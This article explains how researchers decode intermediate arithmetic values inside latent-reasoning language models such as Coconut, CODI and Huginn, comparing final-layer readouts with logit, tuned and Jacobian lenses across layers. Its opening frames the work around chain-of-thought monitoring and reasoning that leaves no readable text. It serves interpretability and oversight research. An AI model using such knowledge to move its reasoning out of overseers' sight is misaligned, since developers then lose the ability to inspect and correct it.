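# Does decoding latent reasoning at every layer show where intermediate computation happens?

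## Latent reasoning, layers and the three questions about an intermediate value

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model does in its internal vectors without writing out the steps. Arithmetic word problems are convenient for studying it. For example, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 additional people. To find the team's final size, a person could write 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The 8 and the 16 are intermediate values, which are results the task requires before the final answer. A language model may print only 24. If it followed the same steps, the question is where in the model the 8 appeared.

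The question matters in practice because most capable models write their steps down in a text called a chain of thought, which developers read for signs of misbehaviour. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard math problem. A model can do only so much in one step of computation, so it writes out an intermediate result and reads it back as input. When the 8 stays in the vectors, there is no text to read, and anyone who wants the value has to decode the vectors. Researchers have several decoders for this, including the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate layer, and linear probes, which are simple classifiers for a chosen value. They usually decode only the final layer. What decoding the other layers could add depends on how a model moves information around.

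### The grid of layers and positions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a position in a sequence, and turns it into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of this list as hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small and 96 in GPT-3. Positions and layers can be drawn as a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Asking where the 8 is means asking which cell of the grid it is in, and a layer-by-position map is a table of what a decoder recovers in each cell.

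Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The vector at any point is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and the output of every layer below, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own; layers pass information by adding to it and reading what earlier layers added. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, as some components appear to do. So if layer 4 adds an 8, the 8 may still be there at layer 10, even though layers 5 to 10 had no part in producing it. Decoding the 8 at layer 10 shows only that the model had it by then.

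Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions and consists of several heads working in parallel. At every position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. (This "value" is a vector, and has nothing to do with intermediate values such as 8.) The head multiplies the query at position i with the key at position j to get a score, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to one. It then mixes the value vectors in those proportions,

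rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

and a further matrix maps the mixture back into the residual stream at position i. A position can draw only on itself and on positions to its left. The weights determine where a head fetches from, while separate matrices determine what it carries across, so a large weight on the token "5" is evidence about the source and leaves the cargo open.

The second part of a layer, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. In the team problem, one might expect attention to bring the 3 and the 5 together at some position and the feed-forward network to turn them into 8, though the architecture doesn't require this. The feed-forward network is also harder to understand than attention. Elhage and colleagues left it out of most of their analysis because they had much less success with it.

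An output matrix W turns the last layer's vector h into one score for every word in the vocabulary, and softmax(Wh) gives the probabilities of the next word. If 24 has the highest probability at the last position, the model prints 24.

When an attention head in layer 7 reads from an earlier position, it gets that position's residual stream with the contributions of layers 1 to 6 only. Within a single pass through the stack, information can move to later positions and higher layers, but never to lower layers. If the model first forms the 8 in layer 9, later positions cannot read it before layer 10 in that pass.

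### Three settings for reasoning without text

The simplest case is an ordinary model that has to answer immediately. It gets one pass before the first word of its answer, so it has to compute the 8, the 16 and the 24 at successively later layers. To measure what models can do under this restriction, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output format constraints to stop them from writing any reasoning before the answer. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses planning problems on which a model cannot beat chance without several internal steps. Models found deeper strategies on their own than earlier work had suggested, but they fell well short of the 15 or more steps that even small transformers can execute in one pass after training on a carefully graded curriculum.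 This suggests that the layers can carry out more steps than ordinary training teaches a model to take.

A model in the second setting gets extra passes without writing anything. Normally a model picks one word from its final scores and takes in that word's vector at the next position, which discards everything else in the final-layer vector. Coconut, the method Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skips the word. It takes the final-layer vector after the model's last normalization step (a rescaling that controls the vector's size) and uses it directly as the input at the next position. A vector fed back in this way is a latent thought, and its place in the sequence is a latent position. One marker opens the latent stretch and another closes it, after which the model writes its answer as usual. Each latent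 thought is the output of one position and the input of the next, starting with the vector the model produces at the opening marker. Comparing two maps therefore requires checking whether each one numbers latent thoughts by output position or input position.

Feeding a latent thought back into the model is simple. Most of the work is in training the model to use it. Coconut starts from a model trained on written solutions and replaces the written steps in stages, from the front. For grade-school math, Hao and colleagues used two latent thoughts per step. In the team problem, the first stage would replace "3 + 5 = 8" with two latent thoughts, the second would replace "8 × 2 = 16" with two more, and the third would bring the total to six and leave no written steps. Training does not require the first pair to hold the 8. It scores the model only on the text that remains after the latent thoughts,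 so it rewards vectors that help the model predict that text, whether or not they preserve the step they replaced.

On the tasks tested, latent thoughts contributed more to arithmetic than to logic. On GSM8k, a standard set of grade-school math problems, a GPT-2 model that answers directly got 16.5% right, one that writes its steps got 42.9%, and Coconut got 34.1%. The staged schedule without latent thoughts gave 21.6%, and the same schedule with blank "pause" tokens instead gave 24.1%. The pause tokens already supply the extra positions, so the last ten points come from what the vectors carry. On ProsQA, a logic task that Hao and colleagues designed to require search, blank tokens did about as well as latent thoughts (96.6% against 97.0%). Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, later cut the latent stretch short on both kinds of task. The models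 rarely needed any of it for logic but always needed some of it for arithmetic, so arithmetic is a good place to look for intermediate values first.

CODI (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does without the stages and trains one set of weights on two tasks at once. As teacher, the model writes out the steps and then the answer; as student, it goes through six latent thoughts and then answers. Both introduce the answer with the phrase "The answer is:", and an extra training term pulls the student's vector at the colon towards the teacher's at every layer. This term is the absolute difference between the two vectors at each layer, averaged over the M layers, and it adjusts only the student. Training therefore sets a target for every layer at the colon but none for the latent positions, which have to supply whatever the student needs to match the teacher at the colon.

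Two details of CODI bear on where to look for the 8. First, Shen and colleagues leave the final written step out of the teacher's text, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. For the team problem, the teacher would write the steps that give 8 and 16, then compute 24 internally. Keeping the last step in lowered accuracy on GSM8k from 43.7% to 31.7%. Second, CODI passes the final-layer vector through a small trained network, with two layers and a normalization step, before feeding it back. The vector decoded with the output matrix therefore differs from the one the next position receives, whereas in Coconut they are the same. Removing the extra network lowers accuracy only slightly, to 42.5%, but the network may change what a decoder finds in the lowest layers at the next position.

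In both methods, information can leave a latent position through its final-layer vector or through attention. Later positions can attend to the latent position at every layer, so they can use information from its lower layers. Neither method guarantees that the information passed through attention is still visible in the final-layer vector.

Vectors that are fed back into a model can still be readable. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes another method, SoftThinking, which feeds back a mixture of word vectors weighted by each word's probability. The words in the mixture can be read off because the method uses them to build it. Latent thoughts in Coconut and CODI don't come with a list of component words.

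The third setting adds depth instead of positions. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model of 3.5 billion parameters, Huginn, that runs the same block of layers over and over before it produces a word. Two opening layers turn the input x into e = P(x). A core block R of four layers starts from a random state s₀ and repeats

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

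for r rounds, and two closing layers turn the last state into word probabilities. The model has eight distinct layers, but 32 rounds give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of rounds at random during training, so that the model would work with many different values of r. With one round it solved none of the GSM8k problems, even when allowed to write its steps; with 32 it solved roughly 35% to 42%, depending on how they matched the answers.

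A cell in Huginn's grid has three coordinates: position, layer and round. The core block receives e in every round, so the 3 and the 5 are always available, and an 8 that appears in round 20 may have persisted from round 6 or may have been newly calculated.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looped layers, in its Astra model. The technique makes less of the model's thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" and, as Hashim notes, did not deny the looping. Twice GPT-4's depth would still leave Astra dependent on written steps for long problems, but would give it more layers in which to hold an intermediate value, such as an 8, that it never writes down.

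### Decodable, computed, used

"Where is the 8?" is three questions about layers and positions: where can a decoder recover the 8, where does the model compute a representation of it from 3 and 5, and where does the model use it to get 24?

The last of these questions requires an intervention. A value counts as used if changing its representation changes the answer in the predicted way. The usual method is activation patching, which replaces a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another. The team problem is useful here because the 8 enters twice, once in the multiplication and once in the final addition. If a researcher changes the 8 to a 9 and both operations use the new value, the model should answer 9 + 18 = 27. If only the multiplication uses it, the model should answer 8 + 18 = 26, and if only the addition does, 9 + 16 = 25. An unrelated answer, such as 61, would show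 only that the intervention had disrupted the model.

The three answers can all differ. In an invented example, an ordinary 12-layer model answers immediately after a prompt that includes "They recruit 5 new members". At the word "members", attention in layer 4 brings in the 3 and the 5, and the feed-forward network adds an 8 to the residual stream in a form that the output matrix barely responds to. In layer 7, a head copies that 8 to the last position of the prompt, where the model turns it into 16 and then 24 from that layer onwards. At "members", layer 12 adds a second copy of the 8, this time in the form that the output matrix translates into the word "8".

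A researcher who applies the logit lens to every cell finds the 8 only at layer 12 above "members". The model computed it at layer 4 and used it at another position. The copy at layer 12 has no effect, because no layer remains above it and the next-word prediction at "members" is unused, since the prompt already supplies that word. Changing that copy to a 9 leaves the answer at 24, while changing the vector after layer 4 makes it 27. A linear probe might have detected the 8 from layer 4 onwards, so even the answer to the first question depends on the decoder.

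If "members" had been a latent position in Coconut, the same reading would deserve more attention, because the top vector there becomes the next input, which the model may well use. The routes would still need tracing separately, as an experiment on a CODI model shows. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, gave the model chains of calculations in which each step needs the previous result. On chains of two and three steps, they could decode all the intermediate results across the latent positions. But the last number in the problem took a separate, nearly direct route to the answer, where the model combined it with the rest at a late stage.

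## What decoding the final layer recovers, and why the other layers may hold more

A latent thought is the vector that a model would normally turn into a word, so the obvious way to look for an 8 in it is to turn it into a word anyway. Shen and colleagues did this when they introduced CODI, multiplying the final-layer vector at each latent position by the model's word vectors and looking at the five highest-scoring tokens.

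In one of their examples, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday and 6 times as many on Tuesday. His total for Monday to Wednesday is 41 miles, and the question is how far he walked on Wednesday. The written solution is 4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28 and 41 − 28 = 13. At the marker that opens the latent stretch, CODI's top token is already 24, so the model has done the first multiplication before it receives any latent thought. Over the next six positions, the top token alternates between punctuation, first an exclamation mark, and 28. The answer, 13, appears only when the model prints it, which fits CODI's training, where the teacher's text leaves out the final step.

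Shen and colleagues then took every problem that CODI had answered correctly and compared the decoded numbers with the intermediate results in the reference solution. A number counted as a match if it was among the top five tokens. The match rate was 97.1% for problems with one step, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three. Even if a problem counted only when all its results matched, the rate for three-step problems would be about 91.5% if each result were missed independently at the one-step rate, so longer chains are harder to decode. The rates exclude problems that CODI answered incorrectly. They also depend on numbers being short, because this method decodes only a number's first token, and a number like 35649 takes up several.

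CODI's latent thoughts may contain more than the numbers that can be read from them. Shen and colleagues trained an ordinary GPT-2 to write only the intermediate results they had decoded from CODI, then the answer. It solved 34.0% of GSM8k, compared with 43.7% for CODI and 19.1% for a GPT-2 that answers directly. Adding the decoded operators, such as × and +, raised its score to 35.7%. They concluded that CODI learns more than its readable results contain. The comparison is loose, though, because CODI also learns to write full solutions, which could explain some of its lead.

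A more serious difficulty is that similar numbers also appear in models without latent thoughts. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated the matching test with several controls. One control followed Coconut's training schedule but received learned blank tokens at the latent positions, with nothing fed back. Its decoded tokens matched an intermediate result more often than CODI's did. A GPT-2 trained only to write out its steps showed some of the same alternation between readable and unreadable positions. Untrained GPT-2 scored near zero, so the matches reflect something the models learned, but they are not evidence that the feedback produced it.

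### Searching for a whole solution

Matching single numbers is weak evidence that a model follows a solution from start to finish. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore looked for complete solutions, including operands, in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 Small and on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They decoded the top ten tokens of each final-layer vector on 1,194 GSM8k test problems. For three of the four models, ten tokens cover at least 90% of the probability on a typical problem. For the CODI model built on Llama, the same coverage would take about 5,000 tokens.

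Their search works backwards from the last step of a known correct solution. It first checks whether that step's result is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. It then looks at earlier positions for the step's operands, then at still earlier positions for the operands of the steps that produced those, and so on. The search ignores operators, which rarely appear in a readable form in these models. A solution counts as found only if the search can locate every step.

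In one worked example, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and she finishes 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The table lists some of what the GPT-2 Coconut model's final-layer vectors decode to. Thought 0 is the vector the model produces at the opening marker.

| Thought | Input at the position that produces it | Some decoded tokens, with their rank |
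|---|---|---|
| 0 | opening marker | answer marker (1), 3 (2), 10 (3), 30 (10) |
| 1 | thought 0 | 30 (1) |
| 2 | thought 1 | end-of-text marker (1), "whereas" (3), "plus" (10) |
| 3 | thought 2 | answer marker (1), 5 (2), 8 (3) |
| 4 | thought 3 | 40 (1) |
| 5 | thought 4 | answer marker (1), 30 (2) |
| 6 | thought 5 | 70 (1) |

The search works backward from the printed 70, which requires an earlier 30 and 40. It finds the 30 at thought 1 and the 40 at thought 4. The 40 requires an earlier 5 and 8, which are both at thought 3, and the 30 requires an earlier 3 and 10, which are both at thought 0. Every required number appears early enough, so this solution counts as found even under the strictest rules.

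Under those rules, the search succeeded on 54% of the problems that the GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly. Many problems have more than one valid solution, and accepting any from a larger collection raised the rate to 65%. Also letting the search take operands from the question raised it to 93%. This is reasonable because every latent position can attend to the question, so it doesn't need to store the 3 and the 10. But it also makes the test easier, since the search then mostly has to find intermediate results. For the other three models, the search found a solution for 65% to 71% of correct answers when it could use numbers from the question, but only 8% to 17% when it couldn't. These models seem to store results in a readable form and leave the operands in the question.

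Ten tokens at each of several positions include many numbers, so some solutions should match by chance. To measure how often this happens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the same search with five solutions taken from other problems of the same length. At least one of the five matched in only 2% to 8% of cases, even when numbers from the question were allowed, so chance explains little of the result.

The success rate falls as solutions get longer, from 99% on two-step solutions to 38% on five-step ones for the GPT-2 Coconut model, and from 85% to 20% for the GPT-2 CODI model. Some of the misses come from the search. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 36 and Rani has 46, and the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76 before adding Rani's 46. Decoding the model's thoughts yields 36, 46 and the total of 122, but not 76. Dilgren and Wiegreffe infer that the model added the three numbers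 in one step, which their collection of solutions doesn't include. For reasons like this, they treat their rates as a lower bound on what a better search would find.

The search also finds a correct solution in 24% to 36% of the cases where the model's answer is wrong. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she started with. The GPT-2 Coconut model answered 140, apparently because it added the 40 to the 100 instead of subtracting it. The correct answer, 60, still ranked sixth among the tokens at the answer position, so the search counted the correct solution as found. A full chain of numbers can therefore be decodable even when a different calculation determines the answer.

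### Checking steps by editing the question

The backward search needs a correct solution, so it can't be used on a problem nobody has solved. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, doesn't need one. At each thought, it treats the highest-ranked whole number as the result of some step, then lists the arithmetic that could have produced it from numbers in the question, earlier results or numbers decoded shortly before. Usually several candidates fit, and the method decides between them by editing the question.

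In one example, Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. One of the CODI model's thoughts decodes to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. Changing each number in turn gives results that match the subtraction in all three cases and the longer sum in only one. When the 22 becomes 23, the thought changes to 18, as it would under either calculation. When the 5 becomes 6, the thought changes to 16, which matches the subtraction, while the longer sum would give 18. When the 10 becomes 20, the thought stays at 17, while the longer sum would give 7.

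Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied this to 460 problems in which all the numbers are different and each fits in one token. For the GPT-2 Coconut model, they could assemble a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three edits, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 93% probably includes some false steps, since the wrong account of Ali's medals also passes one edit. The 67% is more trustworthy but may be too low, because a step also fails when the model makes a mistake on an edited question. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. They were also up to 49 points lower for Coconut on the larger Llama model than on GPT-2, while the two CODI models differed by at most 8 points.

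If changing 22 to 23 in the question changes the 17 at that thought to 18, the second number depends on the first, and coincidence is no longer a plausible explanation, as it would be with matching alone. But an edit to the question can alter every cell in the grid, so it shows only that the model did the subtraction at that position or an earlier one, which could have happened in any layer. It doesn't show that the answer depends on the 17 in that vector, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that it does.

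### What a final-layer reading leaves open

Carmen's 30 ranks first at thought 1, and the table fits three accounts of where the model computed it. The model may have multiplied 3 by 10 one position earlier, in the middle layers above the opening marker, before its last layers gave most of the weight to other tokens. The 30 in tenth place at thought 0 hints at this. Alternatively, thought 0 may have carried a 3 and a 10 to the next position, where the model multiplied them. Or the model may have used attention at that position to get both numbers from the question, taking nothing useful from thought 0. The accounts differ in which layers above the two positions would contain a 30.

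The table doesn't explain thought 2 either, whose decoded tokens include an end-of-text marker, "whereas" and "plus". Shen and colleagues suggest that the unreadable thoughts in CODI are placeholders or transitional states, reasoning that one calculation may take more than one pass. If so, a half-finished calculation might be visible in the layers below. It is also unclear where the 30 at thought 5 comes from. Other tokens rank first at thoughts 2, 3 and 4, and then the 30 comes back in second place at thought 5, just before the model adds it to the 40. The model could have carried it along in a form that barely shows up when decoded with the output matrix, retrieved it from an earlier position, or multiplied 3 by 10 again.

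A value may also disappear before the final layer. Suppose that at one position layer 4 produces an 8, layer 7 doubles it to 16, and layer 9 removes the 8. The final layer then shows the 16 but not how the model got it. In the crab problem, the final layer would lack a 76 whether the model added 36, 40 and 46 in one operation or formed the 76 in one layer, added 46 to it in the next and then cleared it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe another problem in which the thoughts show 6, 15 and the final 84 but not the 21 in between. They suggest that the model may have calculated (6 + 15) × 4 as a single step, or that the 21 may be present in another form, since 210 and 2100 are both among the decoded tokens. A third explanation is that the 21 existed for only a few layers, which final-layer decoding could not distinguish from a single-step calculation.

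### The argument for recording every layer

The case for looking at the other layers begins with the residual stream, to which every attention and feed-forward step adds, as *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) sets out formally. If a(ℓ) and f(ℓ) are the two additions in layer ℓ, the vector after L layers is

h(L) = h(0) + Σ [a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)].

Final-layer decoding works from this total, and many different sets of terms add up to the same total. It can't distinguish an 8 added by layer 4 from one added by layer 12, and it misses an 8 that a later layer subtracts. Layers rarely cancel anything exactly, but a faint remainder won't appear in a top-ten list. Decoding h(1), h(2) and so on recovers some of what was added and removed along the way.

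The next premise is that the last layers favour the next output over what the model needs later. They have to do this in ordinary text, where training scores the word a model predicts from h(L). Coconut and CODI don't score a next word at latent positions, but they start from models trained on text and go on writing text after the latent stretch, so the tendency may well persist. Carmen's problem looks like an example, since the marker that introduces the answer ranks first at thoughts 0, 3 and 5, well before any answer is due. In Walt's problem, one of the unreadable positions decodes to the double bracket that closes each equation in the written solutions, which is what would follow a result if the model were writing. The tendency has clear exceptions, since 30, 40 and 70 all reach first place in Carmen's table. But it makes a number's absence at the final layer weak evidence that the model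 lacks that number.

The third premise concerns what attention at later positions can read. A model stores every layer's keys and values at each position in a key-value cache, which later positions read. CODI's code passes this cache from one latent step to the next. Each layer's attention reads the stream as it stands after the layer below, so no head in a 12-layer model ever reads h(12) at the position where the model produced it. Final-layer decoding therefore examines only h(12), the one vector that attention at later positions cannot reach.

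Given these premises, the layer where a value first forms affects how later positions can use it. Suppose a 12-layer model first forms the 8 in layer 10. A later position can fetch it by attention only in layers 11 and 12, which leaves little room to multiply it by 2 and add the result. The fed-back vector would instead supply the 8 at the bottom of the next position, with all 12 layers still ahead. If the model forms the 8 in layer 3, attention can fetch it in any layer from 4 to 12, and the model may never need to feed it back. The final layer can contain an identical 8 in both cases, but a layer-by-position map could distinguish them. It would also suggest a test, since replacing the fed-back vector should change the answer in the layer 10 case but may do nothing in the layer 3 case.

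This reasoning depends on where a value first exists, which can be an earlier layer than the one where a decoder first finds it. If an 8 is present from layer 3 but a lens doesn't find it until layer 10, the map will seem to rule out computation paths that are actually possible. This is a real risk with the logit lens. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 1*, an informal experiment on CODI, found that the lens's predictions stay spread over many tokens until the very last layers. Either CODI finalizes its values very late, or the plain logit lens can't read them earlier.

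Decoding more layers also increases the chance of accidental matches. Seven final-layer vectors with ten tokens each give 70 tokens to search, while decoding all 12 layers gives 840. The 2% to 8% rate that Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured for borrowed solutions applies to the smaller search, and extending their method to every layer would require measuring it again.

### Is the final-layer vector already the right place to look?

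Coconut and CODI, unlike ordinary models, feed their final-layer vector back in as the next input, which is a good reason to decode that layer first. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, says Coconut treats this vector "exactly as if it were the embedding of a real word". The case is stronger for GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to turn words into input vectors and to score output words. A final-layer vector that scores highly for "30" therefore resembles the input the model would have received if it had written 30. On this view, the numbers that matter are the ones the model passes on, and a number that is present at layer 6 but lost by layer 12 is scratch work.

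There is evidence that the fed-back vectors affect the model's answers. When Aswal and colleagues removed the latent thoughts at test time, a Coconut model's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. Accuracy in the control with blank tokens, where removal takes away extra positions but no fed-back content, fell only from 26.4% to 21.4%. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one latent thought at a time to zero and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8k, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more, depending on which thought was zeroed. Some of these changes may only reflect disruption, because a vector of zeros is an unusual input, but the results are hard to explain if the fed-back vectors had no effect on the answers.

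Decoding is useful because it finds a value in a form that needs little further calculation, and a middle layer may hold the 8 in such a form when the final-layer vector only implies it. This holds even though the middle layers could be calculated from other vectors. Aswal and colleagues define each latent thought as a function of the question and the thoughts before it, so the question and the fed-back vectors together determine every other vector in the latent stretch. If that made decoding the middle layers redundant, decoding any layer would be redundant, since a model with fixed weights calculates everything, including the 8, from the question alone.

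Even when the final-layer vector is the right one to examine, decoding it with the output matrix may miss information. A token's score is the product of its row in that matrix with the vector, so a part of the vector that has only a small product with every row hardly affects the top ten tokens. The next position still receives that part, and its first layer applies different matrices, which may produce large outputs from it. In CODI, the vector also passes through a small trained network between the two positions, which can amplify a component that barely affects the token scores. A readable 30 is therefore good evidence that the fed-back vector contains a 30, but an unreadable thought, such as Carmen's thought 2, could still contain almost anything.

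The feedback also stops before the answer begins. In Carmen's problem the model feeds back thoughts 0 to 5, and its next input is a closing marker that is the same for every problem. The model does not feed back thought 6, so changing that thought's final-layer vector could not change the answer, even though its 70 is the clearest number in the table's last row. (A 70 in a lower layer at the same position could still matter, because later positions can attend to it.) CODI likewise discards its last vector, which in Walt's problem is the one that decodes to 28 for the third time. From the closing marker onwards, the latent stretch contributes to the answer only through attention. This includes the thoughts that the model did feed back. They are the inputs at their positions, so the first layer's attention can read them directly, and higher layers can read what the model has since computed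 from them.

It is less certain how much the models rely on attention during the latent steps themselves. Li and colleagues altered one step, read out the answer at each later step, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer shifted. In models that write out their reasoning, the largest shift was mostly at the very next step. In latent models it often came later, and in Coconut altering an early step frequently had the largest effect at the last step. Direct attention from later positions to earlier ones could explain this pattern. Another explanation is that answers become easier to disturb near the end, though the same measurement on written reasoning shows no such pattern. The separate route that Liang and Pan found for the last number in a CODI problem also bypasses the chain of fed-back vectors.

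Two informal posts on CODI by one author suggest the same. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 4* reports that steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour, worked on the key-value cache but failed on the hidden state. In *Latent Reasoning Sprint #3*, some changes to the cache even raised accuracy, for reasons the author had not yet found. Steering the hidden state may have failed only because the chosen direction was wrong, so these results are a hint at most.

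The blank-token control of Aswal and colleagues is the firmest evidence on how far final-layer decoding can be trusted to show what the feedback carries. The control model has no feedback, so its final-layer vectors at the latent positions are never used as input, and those positions can affect the answer only when later positions attend to them in lower layers. Yet decoding the final layer at the latent positions yields intermediate results more often than in CODI. A model can evidently have a correct number in its last layer as a by-product of computation that later positions read from lower layers, and the same could be true of some of the numbers in Coconut and CODI.

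## Choosing a decoder for the intermediate layers

A model's output matrix W suits the last layer because training adjusts the two together. Layer 6 of a 12-layer model only has to add information that layers 7 to 12 can use, so it may store an 8 along different directions from the ones the last layer uses to print "8". According to the documentation of *Tuned Lens*, a software package for decoding intermediate layers, representations can rotate, shift or stretch from one layer to the next. Applying W to an intermediate layer may therefore produce nonsense or, worse, a plausible wrong number.

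### A toy model with three tokens

Imagine a model whose vectors have three entries and whose vocabulary consists of "8", "5" and a comma. Let W be the identity matrix, so a vector's first entry is the score for "8", its second the score for "5" and its third the score for the comma. (Real models rescale the vector before applying W, which the example leaves out.) At a middle layer the vector is

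h = (1, 3, 1).

The remaining layers add (h₂ − h₁, −h₁ − h₂, 0), here (2, −4, 0), so the final vector is (3, −1, 1) and the model prints "8". This rotates the vector a quarter turn, moving its second entry into first place. The middle layer already represented "8" strongly, but along the axis that the last layer uses for "5".

A matrix C with rows (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) performs the same quarter turn. The table compares decoding h directly with decoding Ch.

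| Decoder | Vector that W receives | "8" | "5" | Comma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 3, 1) | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| Linear correction C, then W | (3, −1, 1) | 87% | 2% | 12% |

In the team problem, a researcher would probably take that 5 for an operand the model was still holding.

*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), which introduced the logit lens, makes the same point about real models. If every layer rotated the vector before doing anything else, the model would lose no information, but its middle layers would make no sense when decoded with W. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 mostly keeps the same directions from layer to layer. Each layer adds to the vector, so it can easily learn to leave the rest unchanged, and training penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. The strength of both tendencies varies between models.

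A single matrix reproduces the toy model's later layers exactly because they are linear, but it can only approximate the nonlinear layers of a real model.

### The logit lens

The logit lens makes no correction. For the vector h(ℓ) after layer ℓ, it computes

softmax(W norm(h(ℓ))),

where norm is the model's own final rescaling step. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) show in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, this amounts to assuming that all later layers add nothing. The method needs no training, and a map of 12 layers and 7 positions takes just 84 multiplications by W.

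The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, the base of many Coconut and CODI models, but Belrose and colleagues found it unreliable on other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. A latent reasoning model could show its input in a similar way. The vector that a GPT-2 Coconut model feeds back resembles a word's input vector, so an 8 decoded from the top layer at one position may reappear in the lowest layers at the next position without any new calculation.

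The logit lens also gives some tokens too much probability regardless of context. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over a large body of text and compared them with the final layer's average. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. A number that appears at layer 5 across many problems may therefore come from this bias rather than from the problems themselves.

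One remedy is to skip all the remaining layers except the model's last, which partly helped on GPT-Neo. The Coda lens similarly decodes through Huginn's closing layers, and it can give different results from the logit lens.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A(ℓ) and a constant vector b(ℓ):

softmax(W norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))).

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The model's own output is the target, so training needs no human labels. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. For GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 entries, each A(ℓ) has about 590,000 weights. Training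 a new output matrix for each layer instead would take nearly 39 million weights per layer.

The tuned lens predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens does, with much less bias. A lens trained on one model also works fairly well on fine-tuned versions of it. When Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna, a chat model built from it, the loss in accuracy was at most 0.3 bits per byte of text. This suggests that a GPT-2 lens may work on a Coconut model, although Coconut, unlike Vicuna, has latent positions whose inputs aren't words.

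A tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final-layer reading at every layer, and a perfect one would do so as far as the information at each layer allowed. In the crab problem, the final layer shows the total of 122 but not the intermediate 76, so training would reward the lens for predicting 122 at layer 7 rather than 76. Improving a tuned lens therefore makes every row of the map look more like the last row, which reduces the differences between layers that the map is supposed to show.

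### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a correction with a different aim. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they asked how a small change to a middle-layer vector would change what the model goes on to produce. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the final vector's ith entry changes when the middle vector's jth entry changes. In the toy model, this matrix is exactly C.

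In a real model the derivatives vary with the context, so the lens uses their average:

J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t.

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector after layer ℓ at position t, and h(L, t′) is the final vector at the same or a later position. E stands for the average over positions and over a body of ordinary text. The readout is then

softmax(W norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))).

Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix I gives softmax(W norm(I h(ℓ))) = softmax(W norm(h(ℓ))), which is the logit lens. The two lenses also agree at the final layer if that layer is the target, since the derivative of a vector with respect to itself is the identity. For their main results, Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

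Averaging over many texts matters because an 8 can affect the output in many ways. In one context it leads to a 16, in another to the word "octopus", and in many contexts it makes the model somewhat more likely to output "8" eventually. Averaging tends to cancel the effects specific to particular contexts and leave the common one. Including later positions also helps, because a number may be useful long before the model would write it.

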